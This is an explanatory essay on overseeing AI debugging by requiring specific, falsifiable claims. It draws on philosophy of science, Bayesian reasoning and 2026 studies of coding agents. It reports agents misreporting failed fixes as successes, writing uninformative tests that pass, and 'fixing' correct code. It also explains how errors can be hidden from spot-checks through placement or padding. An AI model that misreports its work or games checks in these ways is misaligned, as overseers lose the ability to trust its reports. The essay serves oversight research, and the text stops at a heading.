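# Demanding Falsifiable, Specific Claims When Overseeing AI Debugging

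## What it means to ask for a falsifiable explanation of a bug

Debugging means finding out why a program misbehaves and fixing it. AI models now do a good deal of this work. They read, run, and edit the code, then write a report on what was wrong, and someone has to decide whether to believe it. One proposal for making that decision easier is to require the model to give a falsifiable explanation, which names in advance an observation that would show it to be wrong. The idea comes from the philosophy of science.

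### Failure, defect, root cause and patch

A failure is visible misbehaviour, such as a crash or a wrong total. A defect is a mistake in the source code. *How Failures Come to Be*, the opening chapter of Andreas Zeller's textbook *Why Programs Fail*, calls the step between them an infection. Running the defective code produces a wrong value in the program's memory, which later becomes visible as a failure. The defect may be thousands of lines away from where the failure appears, so debugging means following the chain backwards from the failure. The root cause is the defect whose removal would have prevented the observed failure. A patch is a change to the source code intended to fix that defect.

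Programmers judge patches mostly by tests, small programs that run part of the software and compare the result with what the tester expected. Passing tests don't prove that the patch works or that the explanation that came with it is right. In *Fixing the Defect*, a set of lecture slides, Zeller uses the term "ignorant surgery" for fixing a symptom without finding its cause. In the example, a program that adds up deposits gets the balance of account 123 wrong, and the programmer "repairs" it with a line that adds 45.67 whenever the account number is 123. The balance now comes out right and a test of it would pass, but nobody has learned why the balance was wrong.

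A passing test may also have nothing to do with the bug. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes a date-formatting routine that mishandles regional settings. An AI agent (a model that can run commands and edit files on its own) changes the routine, then writes a test that checks whether the output is text. The test passes, but it would have passed before the change too. To find out how common this is, Xu and Wu reran the agents' checks from 643 repair attempts on the original, buggy code. Of the passing checks they could compare this way, 46.0% carried no information about the bug. In 23.8% of the attempts without extra feedback, the agent submitted a patch with no better evidence than such a check.

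Even a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new can mislead. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) examines a repair to Django, a framework for building websites. The bug was that a command to flush output, which means sending it immediately instead of holding it back, had no effect. A model's patch made the program flush every time it wrote anything. The official test passed because it checked only whether a flush had happened at some point, but the command still did nothing. The patch also broke outputs that support writing but not flushing. Researchers call a patch that passes the available tests a plausible patch, whether or not it is correct.

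### The overseer's position

The overseer is the person or checking system that must decide whether to accept a model's diagnosis or fix. Human overseers are finding it harder to check a fix by reading the changed code. *ExplainBench*, a 2026 benchmark for coding agents' explanations, observes that agents now change tens to hundreds of lines at a time, which makes manual review increasingly infeasible, so developers turn to the explanations instead. It also found that these explanations often describe incorrect patches as correct.

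Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at a single large company. The developers worked under time pressure and found agent-written code difficult to review. Some had started to treat test results as guarantees of correctness, an inference that the Django case undermines. In a survey of 203 developers, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. The steps a model took to reach its diagnosis can therefore go unexamined even when developers review the resulting code.

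The overseer may also know the code less well than someone who had written it unaided. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes an experiment in which coders with AI assistance scored 17 percent lower than those without it on a later quiz about the software library they had just used, with the widest gap on questions about debugging. One quiz is weak evidence of a general loss of skill. But an overseer needs debugging knowledge to notice a wrong diagnosis, and without it must rely mainly on a report written by the model whose work is in question.

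### Two reports on the same bug

Suppose a company runs a nightly job that copies the day's orders into a billing table. Several identical processes, called workers, share the job. To avoid writing an order twice, each worker first checks a cache, which here is a shared list of the order numbers already written. On some nights, a few orders still end up in the table twice. The overseer asks a model for the cause, and it answers, "The duplicates come from a race condition in the cache." A race condition is a defect that causes harm only when two activities happen in the wrong order. The answer sounds expert and may well be true.

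A different report on the same job might run as follows.

> A worker looks up the order number in the cache at line 212 but adds it only at line 219, after writing the record. If worker B looks up the same number after worker A has looked it up but before A has added it, both find nothing and both write the order. For each duplicated order, the log will contain two "not in cache" entries from different workers, both earlier than the first "added to cache" entry. Making the lookup and the addition a single step that no other worker can interrupt will stop the duplicates.

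This report is longer, but its length is not what makes it falsifiable. It is falsifiable because the overseer can write down, before opening the log, the results that would sink it. A duplicated order with only one "not in cache" entry would do so. So would a second lookup that came after the addition, or duplicates that kept appearing once the lookup and the addition had become one step. (Since the duplicates appear only on some nights, a few clean nights after the change may be luck, and how much they count depends on how often the job failed before.)

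Suppose the real cause is that the scheduler restarts the job whenever it runs for more than an hour, and the restarted job begins with an empty cache. The log would then show the two lookups far apart, with an "added to cache" entry between them, which would refute the line-212 report. The same log would not refute "a race condition in the cache", because someone defending that claim could call the restart a kind of race, and if a patch to the cache failed to help, could say that the race must be in some other part of the cache.

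It also matters that the report predicts something the overseer can see. *CSE 15L, Spring 2010* (2010), the notes for a UC San Diego programming course, separates observations, such as "The program printed 42," from interpretations, such as "The program worked." Seeing two log entries in a certain order is an observation. If the model had predicted only that the job would "behave correctly" after the patch, the overseer would have had to choose the standard of correctness, and could have chosen a lenient one.

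### Specific, checkable, cheap to check, true

A report can have some of these four properties without the others, though they are easy to treat as one because the line-212 report seems to have at least the first three.

A claim is more specific the more it rules out. Anyone can test "Something in the nightly job causes the duplicates" by holding the job back for a night, and it is probably true, but it rules out too little to help someone fix the job. The claim that on 3 March worker B read the cache forty microseconds before worker A wrote to it rules out nearly every other course of events, but if the log gives times only to the nearest second, no observation can now contradict it. Some added detail rules out nothing. A report might cite line 212, then add that extra logging could hide the collision and that the patch could move it to another line. Both remarks can be true of real race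 conditions, but together they mean that failing to find a collision at line 212 would not count against the report.

Some checkable claims take far more work to check than others. Searching a log for two entries takes a minute, but checking a claim that duplicates occur only when a network link drops in the last minute of the month may take years. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running such systems, argues that verification has to take less effort than uncritical acceptance, because a reviewer who can approve with one click always weighs that click against the effort of looking. The number of claims adds to the work. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) analysed 400 repair attempts by four AI models and found about 191 checkable claims in the reasoning behind each attempt. At least 9.6% of the claims were faulty, or about eighteen per attempt, and most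 of the successful attempts contained errors too. Two-thirds of the incorrect patches traced back to faulty claims, so checking would have been worthwhile, but only for an overseer who could tell which few claims the patch depended on.

A falsifiable claim is one that evidence could show to be wrong if it were false. That gives no reason to think the claim is either true or false. The line-212 report may be wrong in every detail while the vague one is right.

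### From Popper to the debugging log

The philosopher Karl Popper popularized falsifiability as a way to tell science from its imitations. In *Science*, a lecture on his own early work, Popper (1957) recalled describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. The case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings, but Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child. Popper came to think that this ease was a weakness. Adler's theory could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dies trying to save the child. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, and it would have been refuted if astronomers had found no such shift. Popper concluded that a good theory forbids things, the more the better, and that a confirmation should count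 only when the prediction was risky. The explanation "a race condition in the cache" has the same weakness as Adler's theory, since it fits a collision between workers and a restarted job equally well.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* reports that Popper also wanted people to set the criteria for refutation beforehand, because afterwards an ingenious defender can reinterpret almost any result. The entry also notes that a single counter-instance logically refutes a general law, but in practice the observation itself may be mistaken. In debugging, an overseer who checks the line-212 report against the log is also relying on the clocks that timestamped it. If two workers run on machines whose clocks disagree, the log can put their entries in the wrong order and make a true report look false.

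Zeller carried the idea over to software. Lecture slides from Saarland University (2002) already offer the scientific method as a way to find the causes of failures without relying on intuition. In *Scientific Debugging*, a later chapter of the same textbook, Zeller credits Popper and advises programmers to treat a failing program as if it were a natural phenomenon. He also advises them to log a hypothesis about the cause, a prediction that follows from it, an experiment to test the prediction, the observation, and a conclusion. His worked example is a small program that should sort the numbers 11 and 14 but prints 0 and 11.

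| Hypothesis | Prediction | Experiment | Observation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The printed 0 is really in the list | The first item is 0 just before printing | Inspect it with a debugger | It is 0 | Confirmed |
| The data are sound until sorting begins | The sorting function receives 11, 14 and a size of 2 | Inspect what it receives | 11, 14, 0 and a size of 3 | Rejected |
| The size of 3 causes the failure | With a size of 2 the output is right | Set the size to 2 by hand | Output is right | Confirmed |
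| The call to the sorting function passes a size that is one too large | Subtracting one in the call cures the failure | Change that line and run again | Output is right | Confirmed |

Rejecting the hypothesis about the sorting function narrows the search the most. It rules out the obvious place to look when a program sorts badly and directs the programmer to the line that calls the function. The two experiments below the rejected hypothesis are counterfactual tests, in which the programmer changes only the alleged cause and checks whether the effect changes. Zeller calls the surviving theory a diagnosis if it explains the earlier observations and also predicts later ones, such as the disappearance of the failure after the fix. He notes that a successful fix does not show that the program is free of other defects. He also lets programmers try quick guesses before following the full procedure,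 but says they should turn to the log if they have not found the defect after ten minutes.

Language models can fill in such a log. Kang, Yoo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging*, built a system in which a model does this and can use a debugger. Straubinger, Kreis and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging*, asked a model to write tests that expose small artificial defects. They instructed it to predict exactly what will happen and warned it against broad predictions, such as that a program will "behave differently" under some input.

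The demand is easy to state, but its effect on the model's explanations is harder to establish. It might make wrong explanations rarer, make them easier to catch, or only make them more detailed. They would become rarer if writing a prediction and running an experiment led the model to drop bad hypotheses before reporting them. They would become easier to catch if overseers actually carried out the checks. There is a logical reason to worry that they would only become more detailed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Popper held that the more a theory says, the less probable it is. If the collision at line 212 is the cause, "a race condition in the cache" is also true, but the race condition could be at a different line, so a model that must name the line has more ways to be wrong. It can also write "line 212" and a predicted log entry without opening the file or the log.

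## How AI explanations of bugs go wrong, and how often

Running tests can show whether a patch works, but not whether a written explanation of it is accurate. *ExplainBench*, the benchmark that found agents describing incorrect patches as correct, tests explanations by having a second model use them. An agent tries to fix a bug and explains what it did. The second model then answers multiple-choice questions about the bug and the patch using only that explanation, which it should be able to do if the explanation is accurate and complete. The correct answers come from running the code, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the writing.

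### An exam on the explanation

The study's figures here come from two Chinese news articles. The more detailed one, 新浪网's *AI代码助手频繁"说谎"?* (2026), describes four types of question. Each asks about either intent (what the program should do) or effect (what the agent's patch made it do), for either the whole program or a single location in the code.

| | Intent | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole program | A test states a rule that should hold for every valid input, with the key condition blanked out. Which condition belongs there? | Here is the complete test. Does it pass before and after the patch, or does it stop with an error, and at which line? |
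| Single location | At the point where the bug changes the program's behaviour, what value should this expression have? | What value does the expression have after the agent's patch, or did the patch change nothing? |

In the nightly billing job, the answer to a question about whole-program intent might be that each order number must appear only once in the table. A question about local intent might be what the cache lookup at line 212 should return for an order that another worker is already writing. To find such locations, the researchers recorded the program's variables step by step, with and without the developers' fix, and looked for where the two runs diverged.

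The researchers chose GPT-5-mini as the second model because they wanted a fairly weak one. A strong model might work out the answers for itself and make a poor explanation look good. They also had two people answer 40 of the questions, with a third settling disagreements. The human answers matched the model's with a Cohen's kappa of 0.7, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The bugs came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real bugs. The researchers could use 297 of them. In 67 of the others, recording the variables changed how the program behaved.

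Of the five agents compared, trae-agent fixed the most bugs (82%) but ranked fourth for its explanations, with a score of 0.558. OpenHands ranked fourth at fixing, with 73%, and first at explaining, with 0.597. Mini-SWE-agent came last in both, fixing 59% of the bugs and scoring 0.435. The gap between first and fourth place in explanation is small, so the order of the top four may not mean much, but the results do show that a high repair rate doesn't guarantee good explanations. Even with the best explanations, the second model failed about four questions in ten.

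The scores were much lower for questions about a particular place in the program than for questions about the whole program. OpenHands scored 0.723 on whole-program intent and 0.353 on local intent. ITBear's *AI代码助手“说一套做一套”？* (2026), the other news article, gives averages of 0.62 and 0.38 across all five agents. Some of this drop comes from the questions themselves, because an accurate explanation can leave out the one value that a local question asks about, and then the second model cannot answer. But details like these made the line-212 report testable, and agents' explanations seldom supply them correctly.

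### Vague about the goal, wrong about the result

Every question in the exam also has the option "the explanation does not contain enough information". If the second model chooses it, the explanation was too vague. If it chooses a wrong answer instead, the explanation probably misled it. An overseer can notice that a report leaves something out, but has no similar sign that a statement is false.

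Vagueness was the main problem when agents explained what a whole program should do. 新浪网 reports that for trae-agent, 32% of questions about this ended in "not enough information" and only about 5% in a wrong answer. The agent's descriptions were usually right but often incomplete.

Agents made different errors when describing what a patch achieved. In 79.3% of the cases where an agent had failed to fix the bug, its explanation still wrongly indicated that the test would pass. For Lingxi and mini-SWE-agent, the figure was 83%. ITBear, which gives these numbers, later puts what looks like the same overall figure at 73%, so the overall rate is best read as about three-quarters. In one case, Lingxi changed a method that never ran during the test that reproduced the bug, so the patch could not have affected the failure, yet the agent reported that it had completely solved the problem. Edits to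 irrelevant code also accounted for 32% of the errors on local effects.

The researchers then built an audit agent, which runs additional tests and rewrites the explanation based on the results. It improved the explanations of all five agents. For mini-SWE-agent, the gain on whole-program intent was 56.1%, and each audit cost about five cents. Of the changes the auditor made, 46% added a comparison of the program's behaviour before and after the patch, and 26% stated what the patch had not changed. Much of the improvement therefore came from adding definite statements that the auditor had run tests to support. Instructing the agents to be more specific, without the tests, might not have worked as well.

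Weaker evidence suggests that the instruction alone helps. OpenHands requires its model to submit a structured explanation, whereas trae-agent's task-completion tool has no field for one. The two agents also differ in other ways, and five agents are too few to separate the causes.

### Bugs found in correct code

All the bugs in that exam were real, but in practice an overseer may also receive an explanation of a bug that does not exist. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues) points out that agents maintaining software will encounter reports of problems that someone has already fixed. The right response is to leave the code alone.

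*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) studied what happens when a model repeatedly looks for bugs in a program. The study used 20 programming-contest problems and 40 submitted programs for each, some correct and some not. A program counted as correct if it passed all the hidden tests. In each round, a model looked for bugs and fixed what it found. The resulting program then went back to the same model, which had no record of the earlier rounds.

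They measured two rates. The repair rate, α, is the chance that an incorrect program becomes correct in one round, and the damage rate, β, is the chance that a correct program becomes incorrect. They had 16 combinations of model, editing method, randomness setting and starting state, and in 15 of them the damage rate was higher. In one, where Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fixed one bug at a time in programs that had started out correct, β was 29.3% and α was 6.2%. If both rates stayed constant, the share of correct programs would settle at α/(α + β), or about 17%, however many had been correct at the start. (The rates did vary with the starting state, so this is only a rough guide to where such a loop leads.)

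The gap was much narrower when the model rewrote the whole file. In the one-at-a-time method, the model was asked for the single most important bug, which may have encouraged it to find one, although it could answer that there were none. In some runs, the model kept making and reversing the same change without settling, and in some of these loops the program alternated between correct and incorrect.

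Wang-Lin and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B, the smaller of their two models. They calculated the average difference between its activity on files it confidently judged to be buggy and its activity on files it confidently judged to be clean. When they shifted the model's activity away from the buggy pattern and toward the clean one, it stopped editing, so it left all the correct programs intact but fixed none of the broken ones. This suggests that telling a model to be more cautious may not help an overseer much.

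Both models are small and old by late-2026 standards. A newer study of code review, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), found far better detection: models missed only about 1% of buggy programs. When a model rejected a buggy program, its explanation almost always identified the right change. But the models rejected 14.0% of correct programs when asked for a verdict and an explanation, and 16.0% when asked for a fix as well.

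Suppose ten programs in a hundred are buggy. At the higher rate, an overseer would receive about ten true alarms and fourteen false ones, each with an explanation and a proposed fix. The number of false alarms depends partly on whether one counts programs that fail only at the limit of a number's range as buggy. The explanations of real bugs may be excellent, but the overseer doesn't know in advance which ones those are.

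### Judging finished work

Researchers planted the bugs in that code-review study. Models seem to have much more trouble with mistakes that arise naturally when an agent writes code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each review 2,180 finished implementations. Half were wrong, and each wrong one was paired with a correct one written by the same model for the same request. The reviewers' verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

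The ten models reached that figure in different ways. Seven were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Youden's J summarizes a reviewer's performance as the share of wrong code it rejects minus the share of correct code it rejects. Guessing gives 0 and perfect judgement gives 1, and no model scored above 0.15. Tests written by the reviewers did little better at telling the two versions in each pair apart. The wrong version failed the reviewer's tests and the correct version passed them in only 4% to 19% of pairs.

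The experiment did not test whether an explanation of the code would have made these verdicts better or worse. But an overseer who asks a second model to approve a fix relies on that model's ability to judge code. The strict models also show that not only small, old models find fault with correct code.

The same study used BOBA-Bench to measure what happens when nobody catches the mistakes. The benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests drawn from the histories of real projects, and each request builds on the code the agent left after the previous one. Agents completed 95% of individual requests but only 51% of chains. If requests succeeded independently at 95% each, agents would complete only 36% of chains. A clearer measure of the harm comes from giving agents the same request on two versions of a project. They failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on code containing an unnoticed mistake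 than on the developers' own code. The agents had usually declared the earlier request finished because their own tests passed, but those tests did little to reduce the chance of a mistake.

Cuadron and Gupta also tried telling the agents that verification had failed, without saying which tests. The agents then repaired between a third and a half of their mistakes in one round. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the message after each failed repair, and the share of mistakes repaired rose from 30% to between 54% and 59% over eight rounds. Naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of the basic message. Here the overseer gave the specific claim to the model, and the claim was true because it came from the hidden tests.

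### Staying with the first explanation

An agent has to find a bug before it can fix it, and in a large system its search can settle on the wrong place early. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this search on 120 real failures from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. The agent received the incident report, any accompanying logs or error traces, and the code from before the fix, and had to name the blocks of code that caused the failure. Three people had independently marked the right blocks by working backwards from the developers' fix, then resolved their disagreements.

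GPT-6 Astra did best, finding 86.1% of the right files and 72.6% of the right blocks. It named an average of 3.3 blocks per diagnosis, and more than half of them were not part of the cause. As in the exam on explanations, it was better at finding the general area than the exact place.

Its written explanations mentioned the right functions 83.3% of the time, more often than its diagnoses reached the right blocks. So some explanations must have mentioned the faulty function in passing while the diagnosis identified something else as the cause. A reader who already knew the answer might well judge such an explanation correct.

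The agents' success depended heavily on the incident report. GPT-6 Astra found 94.8% of the blocks when the report named the faulty method but included no usable error trace, and 65.6% when the report included no usable trace and named no relevant code. In the latter case, the agents relied on whatever they happened to look at first.

Two failures of ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, show how this happens. In the first, the key evidence was an error message in a log, which the agents opened early in both successful and unsuccessful runs. In the successful runs, they searched the log for the word "Exception". In the others, they read particular lines or searched for messages about elections (the process by which the servers choose a leader), found some temporary errors and missed the one that mattered. In the second failure, the incident report emphasised the quorum,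 the majority of servers that must agree before the system acts. The agents searched the folder of quorum code, but the defect was in the folder above it, and they reached a coherent but wrong diagnosis.

Jiang and colleagues call this tunnel vision, and they tried to measure it in 124 runs whose records they could analyse. In 98 of these, the agent's final diagnosis included at least one of the first two source files it had opened, and 71 of the 98 succeeded. Only nine of the other 26 did. Agents evidently do well when they start in the right place and seldom recover when they don't. Sticking with the first idea may not cause the errors, though, because harder bugs probably take more searching and also produce more wrong answers. In addition, 103 of the 124 runs used a tool that the researchers tested on the full benchmark only with two older models, so the newest models may be better at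 changing course.

The same model can also give different diagnoses of the same failure. Over three attempts, GPT-6 Astra's results varied substantially on 14 of the 120 incidents, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's on 36. An overseer normally sees only one attempt and can't tell whether another would have given a different diagnosis.

A diagnosis can score badly and still explain the failure correctly. The researchers examined 20 diagnoses that identified none of the marked blocks. Sixteen were wrong or incomplete, but the other four correctly explained how the failure happened and differed from the markings only on where to intervene.

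A poor diagnosis can do harm. In a trial on six bugs, a repair agent edited the right block in 50.0% of attempts when it had a good diagnosis, 11.1% when it had none, and 0% when it had a poor one. Six bugs are too few to be conclusive, but an overseer may sometimes be better off with no explanation than with a wrong one.

### Which of these errors a demand for specific claims could reach

Vagueness is the easiest fault to address, because an agent that must name the line, the value and the expected result can no longer leave them out. But the details it gives may be wrong. In the exam on explanations, a requirement to fill every gap would turn some "not enough information" answers into correct ones and others into false ones, and we can't tell from the existing scores how many of each there would be.

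A demand for specifics could also expose many imaginary bugs. The overseer can ask for an input on which the program goes wrong, along with the actual output and the correct output. If the program is correct, no such input exists, and running the example will show that the program does what it should. This works only if the overseer knows what the program should do. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, studied three models on 832 bugs and found them writing tests that expected the wrong behaviour or left out the conditions that trigger the bug. A model that has invented a bug can also invent the "correct" output, so the correct output has to come from the specification or from someone who knows the program.

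False reports of success, by contrast, are often specific already. "The test passes" is easy to falsify, but asking for more detail adds little if nobody runs the test. An equally simple check of whether the changed method runs when the bug occurs would have shown that Lingxi's patch was useless.

Demanding specific, falsifiable claims is less likely to catch tunnel vision, because an agent looking in the wrong place can still make specific claims that are true. Suppose a program crashes when it reads a damaged record. An agent might blame the code that reads the record and correctly predict the line of the crash, the value that causes it, and even that a check at that line will stop it. None of this explains what damaged the record. To expose the mistake, the overseer would need a prediction that would be false if the fault were elsewhere, such as that the record was still intact when another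 part of the program saved it. The agent is unlikely to offer that prediction if it has never considered that possibility. Failures in distributed systems are also often hard to reproduce, so the overseer may have only the logs to check claims against.

Specific claims make it easier to notice when a diagnosis changes from run to run. Two runs that both report "a race condition in the cache" appear to agree, even if they are describing different defects. If one report names line 212 and the other names the scheduler, the overseer knows that at least one is incomplete or wrong.

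Some errors never appear in the explanation. For nearly all the models in BOBA-Bench, the most common cause of failure was breaking something the agent had not been asked to touch. Agents also left parts of requests undone. An agent can describe its change accurately and in detail without mentioning the feature it broke, so checking each claim would not reveal the damage.

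## Why a specific claim can be tested, and what a passed test shows

A specific claim is never more probable than a vaguer claim that it entails. Suppose the overseer of the nightly billing job thinks there is a 50% chance that a race in the cache causes the duplicates, and an 80% chance that any such race lies in the gap between lines 212 and 219. The line-212 report then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Each further detail multiplies this probability by another number no greater than 1, even though readers tend to find a more detailed story more convincing.

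A specific claim gains more support than a vague one when it comes true. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) borrow an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*. One theory predicts that it will rain in Turin on three days next month, and another predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh. A 30-day month contains 4,060 sets of three days, and the more specific theory allows only one of them. Someone guessing could easily get the number of rainy days right but would hardly ever get the exact dates right.

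Ruling out many outcomes is not enough if none of them was likely anyway. A prediction that the billing log will contain no entries from the year 1850 rules out many possible logs, but it doesn't test the claim behind it, because those entries would be absent even if the claim were false.

### How much a passed test is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours a claim:

P(result | claim true) / P(result | claim false)

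The vertical bar means "given that". Multiplying the odds that the claim is true before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 leaves the overseer's odds unchanged.

The line-212 report starts at 0.4, or odds of 2 to 3. The overseer can test it by checking whether the log entries come in the predicted order. Suppose a true report would pass this test 95% of the time (clocks sometimes disagree) and a false one 20% of the time. The ratio is 4.75, and after a pass the probability is

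(0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76.

Suppose the overseer instead skips the log, applies the patch and waits to see whether the next night is clean. If duplicates appear on one night in ten, a useless patch would be followed by a clean night 90% of the time. A patch based on a correct diagnosis might be followed by one 95% of the time, if it removes only half the collisions. The ratio is now 1.06, and a clean night raises the probability from 0.4 to only 0.38 / 0.92, or about 0.41. If each night were an independent test with the same probabilities, it would take 29 consecutive clean nights to match one passed log test. A failed log test is also more informative, since it would cut the probability to 0.04, while a night with duplicates would cut it only to 0.25.

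These numbers are invented, but the tests coding agents choose for themselves seem closer to the clean night than to the log. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend software in stages, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own test passing. Of these, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. When the previous stage had failed, only 24.5% of the stages that ended with a passing self-test were correct. Better coverage would not have solved the problem. In 239 stages, the agent started from sound code, tested every stated criterion and passed, but failed the hidden tests, most often because its logic was wrong or it had misread the specification. An agent that misreads a specification is likely to write the same mistake into its test.

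A high success rate after a passing test does not by itself mean a high likelihood ratio. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) classified the first passing self-test in 893 runs of one model, Qwen3.6-27B. When the agent had run the file or module that holds the hidden tests, 72% of its patches were right, compared with 60% when it had run other tests from the project. Choosing the right tests evidently helped, but much of the 72% may only reflect how many patches were right to begin with.

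*SWEPatchTest* (2026) ran generated tests against a pool of 82,579 candidate patches and recorded how often they accepted correct patches and how often they rejected incorrect ones. The likelihood ratio of a pass is the acceptance rate divided by one minus the rejection rate. Both rates are needed, because a test that rejects every patch has a perfect rejection rate.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo writes in *Severe Testing* (2025) that data are evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a test that would probably have shown it to be false if it were. She calls the probability that a test would expose a false hypothesis the test's severity. With the numbers above, the log test has a severity of 0.8 and the clean night a severity of 0.1.

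Mayo wants researchers to report severity alongside likelihood ratios, because a ratio can be large even when little has been done to look for flaws. This happens when a claim is compared with a rival that is easy to refute. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it favours "90% of swans are white" over that claim by an infinite ratio, but it does almost nothing to rule out "30% of swans are white". An overseer could make the same mistake by comparing the line-212 report only with the possibility that the job restarted. The ratio would be infinite, because a restart would never produce the predicted log. But suppose a restart accounts for only half the probability that the report is wrong, and the other possible causes would produce that log 40% of the time. A false report would then pass 20% of the time, which could explain the earlier figure.

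A ratio also doesn't reflect whether someone thought of the claim before or after seeing the data. Mayo quotes the statistician George Barnard's remark that there is always a rival hypothesis "that things just had to turn out the way they actually did". Similarly, a model that reads the log before writing its explanation can always produce one that fits, whether or not it is true. Fitting the log is therefore a test with almost no severity.

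van Dongen and colleagues object that Mayo's requirement never asks for a specific claim, and that no test is stringent except in comparison with some alternative. They locate severity in sharp predictions, which make a decisive ratio more likely before anyone runs the experiment. Mayo replies that this leaves out the control of error rates that made severe tests worth having. An overseer need not settle the dispute. Fixing a sharp prediction before opening the log, and choosing one that the serious rivals would get wrong, should satisfy both sides.

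Severity also depends on which claim the overseer draws from the result. Van Dongen and colleagues retell an example of Mayo's in which a plant's cooling water should average about 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and 153 would be an emergency. The average of 100 readings is 152. If the true temperature were 150 or lower, the average would be below 152 more than 97% of the time, so the claim that the water is above 150 has passed a severe test. The claim that it is above 153 has a severity of only 0.16. Similarly, two cache lookups before the first addition are good evidence that workers collide. They are weaker evidence that the collision comes from the gap between lines 212 and 219, because the same gap elsewhere in the code would produce the same log.

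### Checking a sample of the details

A long report usually contains more claims than an overseer can test, so the overseer can check a few at random. If a fraction f of the claims is false and the overseer checks k claims, the chance of missing every false one is about (1 − f)^k, because every claim checked has to be a true one. With a fifth of the claims false, five checks miss them all with probability 0.8^5, or 0.33, and ten checks with probability 0.8^10, or 0.11. The chance is somewhat lower in a short report, because the overseer would not check the same claim twice. Finding ten true claims in ten checks is therefore about nine times as likely if the report is wholly accurate as it is if a fifth of the claims are false.

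The rarer faulty claims are, the more checks it takes to find one. At the 9.6% rate that *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* found in the reasoning of repair models, ten random checks would have a 36% chance of missing every faulty claim. Getting that chance below 5% would take thirty checks.

The formula fails if a model can place its errors where checks are rare. If overseers always look up line numbers but never verify timings, their checks won't catch an invented timing. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. For any fixed pattern of checks, some set of errors would overturn the conclusion but receive no more than a limited share of the checks. How small that share can be depends on how the conclusion rests on its parts.

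Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and a model classifies two-thirds of them as supportive. If the claim is false, the model must have misclassified at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those it counted as supportive, so each random check of the supportive papers has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error. If the model instead counts 50 supportive papers out of 99, a single error overturns the claim, and an overseer would have to check all 50 to be sure. A single error also breaks an argument in which every step must hold. Explanations of bugs usually take this form, tracing the defect through the wrong value to the failure, so an overseer is better off checking the most doubtful step first than choosing steps at random.

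Random checks are also less likely to find errors when most details are irrelevant to the conclusion. Suppose a report has 100 relevant details, 20 of them false. Adding 300 accurate file names and function signatures doesn't improve the diagnosis, but it lowers the false fraction from 0.2 to 0.05 and raises the chance that ten checks find nothing wrong from 0.11 to 0.60.

### Conditions the method needs

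Asking for specific claims and testing them can be expected to work only under certain conditions.

- The claim has to precede the test. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER in which one AI agent designs experiments to test a hypothesis and another carries them out. The designer sees the names of the available tables and columns but none of the data, so it cannot fit its prediction to the result.

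- The overseer, or some neutral party, has to be able to choose the test. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that coding agents now write tests and use the results while they are still repairing the code, which blurs the line between their own checks and an independent assessment. An agent that keeps editing until its test passes has made the pass nearly certain, whatever the merits of its diagnosis.

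- Rival causes have to predict something different. *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, builds this into its scoring. A set of generated tests succeeds only if it passes on the correct patch and fails on every one of a collection of bad patches, some of them taken from an agent's failed attempts at the same problem. POPPER shows the cost of irrelevant tests. A checker normally discards experiments that do not bear on the hypothesis, and when the researchers removed it, the rate at which the system accepted false hypotheses rose from about 8% to 34% on one set of biology questions and from about 9% to 30% on another.

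- Checking has to cost less than redoing the work. If confirming the line-212 report takes as long as finding the bug, the overseer might as well look for the bug.

- The model has to be allowed to abstain. Suppose it knows the cause in 40% of cases and guesses in the rest. If it could say "I don't know" in half of the cases where it would otherwise guess, the probability that a report is right would rise from 0.40 to 0.57 before any test, and the log test would then raise it to 0.86 instead of 0.76. Training that rewards guessing works against this.

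The overseer also needs a source for the probabilities in the likelihood ratio, and the model under examination is a poor source. Huang and colleagues tried a version of POPPER in which a language model estimated the ratios. The system was meant to accept no more than 10% of false hypotheses, but it accepted 15% on one set of questions, 18% on another and under 2% on a third. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models may be better calibrated.

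### A flaw that nobody can find

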